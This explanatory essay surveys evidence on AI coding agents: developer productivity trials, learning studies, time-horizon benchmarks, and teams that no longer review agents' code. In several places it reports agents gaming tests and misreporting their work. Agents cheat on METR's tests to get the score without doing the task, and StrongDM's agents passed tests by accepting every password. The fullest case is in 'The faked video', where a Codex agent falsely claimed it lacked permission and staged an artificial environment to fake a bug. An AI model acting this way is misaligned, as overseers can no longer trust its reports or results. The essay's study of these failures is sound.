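The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. So if a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the typical developer expected to need 76 minutes with it, needed 119, and afterwards thought it had taken 80. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

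The setting was difficult for an AI model because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards, while the model started each task with little information about either. A year later, when agents were far more capable, Goedecke still complained that they lacked knowledge of codebases. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other nine.

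The choice of tasks may have mattered too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant reports keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. The remaining tasks were still assigned at random, so the comparison was fair, but the result was limited to tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand. The same participant thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. That was about right for the 19% figure, but the developers' misjudgement of their own speed remains a reason for caution, because much of the evidence about coding agents since then has come from asking developers how much faster they feel.

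### Developers who wouldn't go back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described its results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The data covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
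| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. METR writes "a speedup of -18%", which some summaries have misreported as a slowdown. Both of the later intervals include zero, so even taken at face value, the data are consistent with AI making no difference.

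But METR doesn't take these results at face value. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said when METR asked that they had held tasks back. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Withholding even one task from a trial can badly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no saving.

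A blogger's analysis of METR's data supports the idea that the tasks developers withheld were ones where AI helps more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, withholding those tasks lowers the measured effect.

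Agents also made it unclear how much time developers should record for a task. Someone who starts an agent on one task may work on another while waiting. Counting the whole wait makes the agent look slow, but counting only the time spent typing instructions may leave out time spent thinking about what the agent was doing. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that having AI changed how much documentation they wrote or the quality of their work.

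METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. It thinks that most of these problems make AI look less helpful than it is, that its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 were probably getting more out of AI than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. This seems right. Developers who refuse $50 an hour to work on their own projects without AI clearly value it, but the first trial showed that developers can value AI and still be wrong about how much time it saves them.

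They may also value it for something other than speed. In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster tasks went and how much more valuable the work was. Either gain can be larger than the other. A developer might use an agent to produce ten small tools that she would never have built by hand, and a comparison of working times would show a huge saving even though the tools were barely worth building. Or she might take as long as before but test the result much better.

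METR avoided the refusals in its next design by letting everybody use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own active time to make a model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast, a large gain between models from the same year. However, the task had a clear numerical target, which suits agents, and the pilot couldn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

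The slowdown of early 2025 has probably disappeared for most kinds of work, but these trials don't show how large the gain has become. They measured how long tasks took and didn't test what the developers knew afterwards.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured both speed and learning. The trial, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, had 52 participants, none of whom had used Trio, a code library for writing asynchronous programs, which can run other tasks while waiting for something such as a server's reply. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

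Participants with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. Either figure is a substantial loss of understanding for very little gain in speed. The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and explain errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned more.

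GPT-4o's age matters less here than in a trial of speed, because the assistant could already do both tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to cause a greater loss, since a person directing an agent has even less reason to think about the code. That is plausible, though they didn't test it.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. They were new only to this library, which is common for working engineers. How much they learned varied greatly with how they used the assistant.

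| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
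| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People in the first three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked follow-up questions about finished code might have learned Trio anyway. The groups were also tiny, so the result doesn't show that asking for explanations is enough for an engineer to learn.

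Results from other experiments conflict on whether AI harms learning at all. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 673 German apprentices in their final year of training for IT jobs. Those with ChatGPT scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher on three tasks, two of which went beyond anything in their training. They also did as well as the control group or better on comprehension questions answered without AI after each task. By contrast, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Renzella, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 55 computer science students wrote small programs in the language C. Students with ChatGPT got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it, both immediately and two days later (39% against 52%).

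The comparison groups may partly explain the different results. Renzella's other students could search the web for answers, but had to read and adapt what they found. The apprentices without ChatGPT had no internet access. Some of them submitted nothing on the hardest tasks, and people who give up on a task may not learn much from it. So people might learn more with AI than they would if they were stuck, but less than if they worked out the answer from other sources. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, since one tested recall of what participants had written and the other tested understanding of the material.

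Studies that only compare users with non-users don't help settle whether AI use harms learning. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on research with 26,000 Chinese school students, but students who were already struggling may be more likely to have AI do their homework. The same problem affects a ten-week experiment cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), in which 32 undergraduates learned a web programming library and those who relied more on AI gained less skill.

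### Fifteen points down, 25 points up

Osmani (2026) cites a different experiment to warn software engineers in *Earning taste and judgment*. Osmani writes that people accepted wrong answers from an AI nearly 80% of the time, and that their accuracy fell about 15 points below that of people without AI while their confidence rose by about 12%.

The figures come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), in which participants solved reasoning puzzles and wrote no code. The puzzles were adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the test's most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of ten cents for the ball, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.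 Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 questions.

The 15-point fall, from the first experiment, applies only when the chatbot was wrong. When it was right, accuracy rose by 25 points, which Osmani leaves out. If the chatbot is right on a fraction *r* of questions and people treat it the same way throughout, the average effect on accuracy is

25*r* − 15(1 − *r*) = 40*r* − 15 percentage points,

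which is positive as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. An average can hide an expensive error, of course, and people's confidence went up even after the chatbot had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the damage without eliminating it.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". *Cognitive Surrender* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes it from offloading, in which a developer delegates the work but still takes responsibility for the answer. The distinction is useful for code, but the experiment measured only whether people checked answers on the day, not whether they lost any ability to check. Nor does the result clearly favour human code review, since Monperrus could cite people's readiness to accept wrong answers as another reason to stop asking them to do it.

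### Judgement as a by-product

Osmani worries more about where good reviewers will come from. He says nearly all of his taste and judgement came from doing routine work, such as fixing bugs and writing standard code, thousands of times. Agents now do that work, so today's juniors may miss the practice, as Bainbridge feared later generations of plant operators would.

Osmani borrows an example from Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft. Two parts of a program run at the same time, and the program fails whenever the wrong one finishes first, which engineers call a race condition. An agent tries to fix this by adding a short pause, so the right part usually finishes first. A senior engineer will see at once that the program can still fail, only less often. A junior tries the program, sees it working and releases it, and the website later crashes. If nobody explains how the crash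 relates to the pause, the junior may do the same thing again.

The argument assumes that people acquire technical judgement mainly by doing routine work, that they won't acquire it some other way, and that somebody will still need it. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives some support to the first assumption, at least for an hour's work on one library. The third depends on how good agents become at judging designs. If they become good enough, losing technical judgement will matter about as little as losing the ability to write assembly language.

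The usual reply concerns the second. Osmani himself thinks juniors can practise deliberately, and suggests seven exercises, including reading far more code than they generate, writing down every mistake an agent makes, building something substantial by hand, and grading fifty real pull requests written by agents. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly advises engineers to slow down and senior developers to coach juniors. This could well work better than the old apprenticeship, much of which was dull repetition with little feedback. But companies have less reason to pay for it. A junior's practice used to produce a fixed bug, whereas grading fifty pull requests produces nothing the company can sell, and the junior may leave for a competitor once trained. Fewer companies may want to hire juniors on those terms.

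AI could also do the teaching. An agent can explain a race condition as many times as a junior likes, or plant one in a practice program and see whether the junior finds it. The German apprentices offer some support for this, since they understood the material at least as well after using ChatGPT on tasks beyond their training. But in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, cited by Brosch and colleagues, Autor and his co-authors found that AI improved juniors' work the most while they had it, yet only senior lawyers did better afterwards, when working without it. Perhaps seniors knew enough to see why the AI's version was better than theirs. If software engineering is similar, AI may be a good teacher mainly for people who have already had the practice that juniors are losing.

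The findings above concern technical judgement. Juniors may now get more practice at predicting what other people will value, because someone who used to spend three months building one feature can release several in that time and watch how customers react to each. None of these trials measured that kind of learning, which is odd given how much the forecast about users with taste relies on it.

### Years of not reading

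No trial has tested the forecast's scenario, in which developers spend years directing agents without reading the code. Shen and Tamkin's participants worked for about an hour, and the patent lawyers for three months. Most of the coding trials also paired each participant with one assistant. *One Developer Is All You Need* notes that few studies cover a developer who directs several agents, as many now do.

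AI companies have records of millions of people using their tools for much longer than that. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records show what people did with AI but not whether they became better at doing it alone. Fan proposes linking the records, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt.

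That would show whether people keep their skills, but a test without AI measures only part of what matters for software. If the clinic's booking system fails in 2030, whoever repairs it will almost certainly have an agent. The useful comparison is therefore between two people with the same agent, one who has spent the previous years reading code and one who has only tried out the results. A trial could randomly assign whole teams to one way of working or the other, then see which teams cope with an unexpected failure or an awkward new requirement. Models would improve several times before such a trial ended, so its results would partly be about agents that nobody used any more. But recruiting might be easier than it was for METR's second trial, because nobody would have to give up AI.

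## Tests of how well agents build, review and judge

Testing the agents themselves can take as little as a week or two, while following teams takes years. The results depend heavily on how the agents' work is checked. Agents now do extremely well when a computer can check their work, less well when it has to satisfy a project's maintainers, and worst when its quality is a matter of expert opinion.

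### What a time horizon measures

METR, which ran the trial that found developers slowing down, also invented the time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of what agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks in a large collection, METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one eight-hour task, in which the agent must rewrite part of a tool for testing share-trading strategies to run on graphics chips, making the tool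 faster without changing what it does.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the agent would complete 96% of one-hour tasks, 77% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 80-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of *h*, or just under seven hours, and its 99% horizon would be about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate. But someone who plans to accept software without reading the code probably cares more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

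A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of newcomers. At the clinic, a "two-hour task" would be one that takes two hours for a contractor who has never seen the booking program, while the engineer who wrote the program might need 20 minutes.

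### Up to 27 hours

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best agents precisely. METR (2026) had expanded the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to show the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight hours or 20. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off from their jobs to attempt one.

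In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. A weakness of the new horizons is that most of the human times are now estimates rather than measurements, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

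How much that matters depends on whether one cares about the trend or the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people really take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had consistently measured people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A similar error in the new figure would put it anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

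A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

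FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, measures what agents can do when the target is clear. Each of its 48 tasks uses a published computer science paper, with the code for the paper's main contribution deleted. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write code that performs better than the specialists' original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48, according to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

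### Would a maintainer merge it?

SWE-bench, the set of problems that made the early agent Devin known, counts a problem as solved if the agent's change passes the project's tests. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI gave up on the best-known version in February. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test may, for instance, require an error message that the instructions never mentioned. Once models solve most of the fair problems, a higher score may only mean that a model has memorized the answer or guessed what the test requires.

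Tests can also accept bad solutions. In METR (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real issues, but when METR's researchers read a sample of its changes, none could be merged as it was. Although the model is long out of date, the gap between passing tests and being acceptable is still a problem for anyone who hopes to judge software by its outcome.

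FrontierCode is meant to measure that gap. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed what they would require of a change. Some requirements are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that fails them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others are scored on the rest of the list. Lu and colleagues report that the first version of FrontierCode wrongly passed bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another test.

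Version 2.0 adds larger changes and more blockers, and its instructions leave more unsaid. Cognition contrasts it with a task from another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of a program for comparing networks. The instructions for that task specify which features to leave out, how to treat the values 1 and "true", and that the result must be at least 5,000 times as fast. Agents are very good at such jobs. FrontierCode's instructions are more like a colleague's message. They might mention a bug in one part of the program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent is supposed to find and fix both. If the clinic's manager complained that patients using their phones could book appointments for dates in the past, such an agent would check the website too.

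The two kinds of test rank models differently.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCS 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 28 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 22 of 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 26 of 48 |

Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Opus 5.5 at beating researchers' code, but got little more than half of Opus's score on changes that have to suit a maintainer. So a model that can hit a measured target can't necessarily work out what somebody would want.

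The best score since then is 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's comparison in November. The average score is the share of solutions without blockers multiplied by the average score of those solutions, so the share of its changes that maintainers would accept could be higher than 49.1% but not lower. If the acceptable solutions scored 80% on average, for example, they would make up about 61% of the total. A human engineer might also score below 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its checks frequently found subtle faults in the original changes. Still, a team that accepted everything from the best available model would probably accept many changes that a careful maintainer would send back.

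### Agents as reviewers

Monperrus would have another agent catch those changes. One result from FrontierCode's audits supports this idea. An agent found a security hole in code that a project's maintainers had already accepted, and people confirmed it. But one find doesn't show how many faults the agent missed or how often it raised false alarms, and a useful test of a reviewer has to measure both.

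False alarms matter because serious faults are rare. Suppose, as before, that one change in 200 has a serious fault, and that an agent reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly objects to 5% of the good changes. Out of 1,000 changes it will flag about 54, of which only four or five have a serious fault. If a person then reads the 54, the team has cut its reading by about 95% and still catches most of the faults. If the objections go straight back to the agent that wrote the code, it will rework about 50 changes that were fine, which is how Goedecke says needless defences accumulate. The same reviewer could therefore be very useful to a team that keeps some human review and a nuisance to one that has none.

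METR uses roughly the first arrangement in its own work. Agents sometimes cheat on its tests by getting the score without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches help flag suspicious attempts, and several people check these before METR settles the result. People have less to read and still make the decision, but cheating that isn't flagged counts as a success.

### Designing a test, scoring an argument

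METR's November update also included tasks with no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

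According to the same summary, newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation could narrowly pass that bar and still not be one the staff would choose to run, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding. Either way, the models improved noticeably within a year but aren't yet good at the task.

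Both tasks are closer to the work of a user with taste than any task in the time-horizon collection. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring. The researchers who scored the designs were also the intended customers, so the task tested the ability to predict what other people will value, which is a form of taste. Scoring an argument resembles judging whether an engineer's case for a new design is sound.

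The evidence is thin, though, because METR had few such tasks. Its researcher Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The low marks for the AI's designs would also be more informative if compared with marks for people's proposals, since METR's researchers presumably discard many of their own ideas. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

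### Inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own employees. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention.

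In OpenAI's November report, subtitled "The jagged frontier", agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Agents that needed help were still useful, since some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

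In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses such figures to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, calling that chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam finds that for real internal tasks, the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then estimates what METR's chart would imply for the same models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The estimates are roughly six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

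Those estimates seem a fair reading of the chart, because a 50% horizon of 27 hours would give an 80% horizon of about seven hours if *b* is 1. A larger ratio in the same essay is less convincing. Naam puts the extrapolated 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50% success and comes from November. Its 80% horizon must be shorter, so the extrapolation was probably well above what METR measured, even allowing for the change of tasks.

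The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios still compare different quantities. METR times people who are new to the code, whereas a company's estimate of how long a job should take is probably based on someone who knows it. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might take a contractor half a day, mostly spent finding the right file. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while employees' requests often have neither. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people score the work as a whole.

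An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with length. Some jobs at a company may be impossible, because the request was confused or the idea behind it was wrong, and Naam's essay includes a reply to critics who raised this. Suppose that a fraction *u* of tasks fail for such reasons. With *b* equal to 1, the 80% horizon becomes

*h* × ((1 − *u*)/0.8 − 1).

With *h* at 27 hours, the result is 6.75 hours if no task is impossible, about 1.7 hours if 15% are, and 20 minutes if 19% are. At 20% it is zero, however good the agent is. So the result can differ 20-fold between two settings even when the agent is equally good at the possible tasks in both.

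But impossible tasks can't explain the whole difference. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on the others should complete about 73% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. If those hours are human working time, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI is between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. This gap is still large, but much smaller than 33-fold, and some of it must come from newcomers' slower times and from METR testing other companies' models too. OpenAI's figure also counts only tasks that agents finished on their own, so it leaves out cases where a person corrects an agent once in an afternoon and still saves most of that time.

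Fithian's result is another reason not to rely much on the exact ratios. Nine and 16 minutes both fall in the range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If the same is true of office tasks, a slight improvement in a model could raise its horizon from nine minutes to 30, and Naam's ratio would fall by two thirds.

Naam's most serious claim is that the gap is growing. If real work were always a fixed fraction of the benchmark, forecasters could correct for the difference. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But at METR's doubling rate, a horizon grows by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months, so the gap would not have tripled even if OpenAI's agents hadn't improved at all. Part of the increase probably comes from forecasts that rise faster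 than METR's own trend. A few months is also a short time for judging a growth rate, so the claim is worth checking again when the companies have published a year of figures.

### Whether judgement will catch up

People who think judgement is a lasting human advantage can point to METR's open-ended tasks and to everything agents failed to do unaided at OpenAI. But judgement may instead lag because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. That requires a quick and dependable way to recognise success, such as tests for code or proof checkers for mathematics. It is much harder to find one for choosing a research direction, or for deciding to store a clinic's opening hours in one place, where the benefits may not appear for years.

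The training explanation fits the evidence better, at least for technical judgement. If models were incapable of judgement, they should not have gone from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year. A company could buy the missing feedback by commissioning training material similar to FrontierCode, which Cognition built to test models. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, each of which took a maintainer more than 40 hours, so it used at least 6,000 hours of expert time. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first productivity trial, 6,000 hours would cost $900,000, a trivial sum for a large AI company.

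Such material covers only what a maintainer can foresee and write down. It is harder to score whether a design will cause trouble in three years. Old repositories provide some of this feedback because they show which designs people later had to undo, but they can't show how the rejected alternatives would have turned out.

None of this shows how fast the gap will close, and Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. It isn't even certain that judgement is improving more slowly than coding. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units the way Celsius does, so claims about big leaps or small steps depend on the choice of scale. There is no common scale for comparing a tenfold longer time horizon with a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above".

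The tests also leave out the customers most software is for. METR's researchers are experts who can recognise a poor evaluation when they read it, but a clinic's patients can't say in advance whether they will still be using a feature in six months. A test could give models and experienced product managers the same descriptions of, say, 200 features and the same information about the customers, then ask which features people kept using. Both sides would need the same information because people often appear to have better judgement when they have only been in more of the meetings. Even if the models did better, people might keep the final say, as OpenAI's staff still do over its research priorities.

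## What teams and developers report about giving up code review

Some teams have stopped reading their agents' code without waiting for measurements of the agents' judgement. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the teams themselves. Many more developers have stopped typing code but still read it, and surveys don't separate the two groups well.

### Twelve weeks of unread code

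The most detailed account is *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), which describes how one of its authors, a professor of software engineering, built a web service in 12 weeks. Claude wrote the code, and the professor inspected almost none of it. The service makes lecture slides and readings usable by people with disabilities, for example by describing pictures in words. The government had required American public universities to do this by April 2026, then gave them another year, and instructors at many of them were doing it by hand. People at several institutions have used the service.

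If the professor could review 400 lines an hour, he couldn't have read all the code. Reading the finished product's 420,000 lines once would have taken 1,050 hours, more than twice as long as twelve 40-hour weeks. He would also have had to read a lot of code that didn't end up in the product, since the repository records 18,662 commits.

He set the goals, the overall architecture and the standards for accepting work, and he made the release decisions. He also directed the construction of tests, automatic checks, instructions and tools to constrain the agents. These total 1.16 million lines, almost three times as much as the product. They include 577 checks written specifically for this project, over 13,000 test methods in one programming language, and 90 programs that feed large numbers of generated inputs to parts of the service.

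The 88 entries in his field notes show what made him intervene. One problem was that agents kept ignoring the boundaries between the program's parts, which eroded its structure. At first he had other agents audit the code. As the program grew, it outgrew an agent's context window, the audits became expensive, and their results varied between runs. He therefore had the architecture written down in a form that ordinary programs could read, listing each part's files, boundaries and checks. Those programs gradually replaced the auditing agents. This is a problem for Monperrus's proposal that agents take over review, because agents failed here at checking architecture, which was also the weakest part of his argument.

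Agents also broke rules nobody had told them about. They usually fixed these mistakes after a check failed, but that wasted time and computing power. The professor designed a tool that looks up which rules apply to the files an agent is about to change and adds only those rules to the agent's instructions.

More worryingly, users reported documents that had passed standard accessibility checkers but no longer conveyed their original meaning. A checker can confirm that a picture has a description, for instance, but not that the description is accurate. The professor replaced those checkers with his own, based more closely on the legal standard.

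So he judged the software by outcome, but he was much more than a user with taste. He had to recognise that several failures came from one weakness in the design, then decide whether to add a check or change the architecture to make the mistake impossible. Claude began to suggest plausible remedies of this kind only once the repository contained examples, so the part of the work that only he could do may have been shrinking within the 12 weeks. When he applied the same lessons to two smaller projects, they started faster but produced new kinds of failure.

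This is a study of one expert with 16 years' experience, who also led the analysis of his own notes. A colleague independently classified ten of the entries and mostly agreed with him. The larger limitation is that he accepted any work that didn't set off an alarm, and the paper gives no rate of faults that reached users. A fault that no check caught and no user reported would be in the product but not in his notes. (He also reports physical strain and neglected relationships, which he blames on obsessive use of the tools.)

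### The faked video

A method that depends on alarms works only if agents can't switch them off. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex agent in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said it had confirmed this with a test. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. The agent falsely claimed that it didn't have permission, but offered to film the test in a separate browser set-up.

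The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu felt something was wrong, tried both versions by hand, and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to produce the failure. Someone judging by outcome would probably have accepted the video. Agents seem to fabricate things much less often now, but METR still has to look for cheating in its tests. A demonstration by the agent that did the work is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone else controls the environment it runs in.

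Luu nevertheless began using agents more, and is comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed. That comfort comes from a decade at Centaur, a processor design company that didn't review code by default. When Luu left in 2013, about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers shared roughly 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. About 80% of the machines generated and ran new tests, and the rest repeated old ones, which took three months to get through. One or two engineers sorted the failures into real bugs and false alarms. Luu says that users ran into fewer than one significant bug a year, and that ordinary software companies, which rely on review, release perhaps a thousand times as many per person.

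This is good evidence that a team can make reliable products without routine review, but Centaur put a lot of labour into testing instead. It employed one tester for every designer, and testing was a career there. Processors also suit this method because their makers have an exact definition of what each instruction should do, so a computer can check whether a random test passed. There is no such definition of how the clinic's booking system should treat a patient who is ten minutes late. Centaur's chips also had human designers, who presumably understood them.

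At work, Luu built a system that turns customer complaints into proposed fixes, but a person still reviews every fix because the company works in the traditional way. So far, nobody has found the system proposing a fix for a bug that didn't exist. That is a good sign for the agents, but it doesn't show what would happen without the reviewers.

### Two teams with rules against handwork

StrongDM, a security software company, forbids the people on its AI team to write or review code. The team began in July 2025 with three people, including the company's chief technology officer, who states both rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026).

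Agents soon found ways around the tests. If a test only checks that a correct password works, for example, a program can pass by accepting every password. The team now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the repository so that the coding agents can't see them. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. Agents also built working replicas of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs. The team can use these replicas to run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

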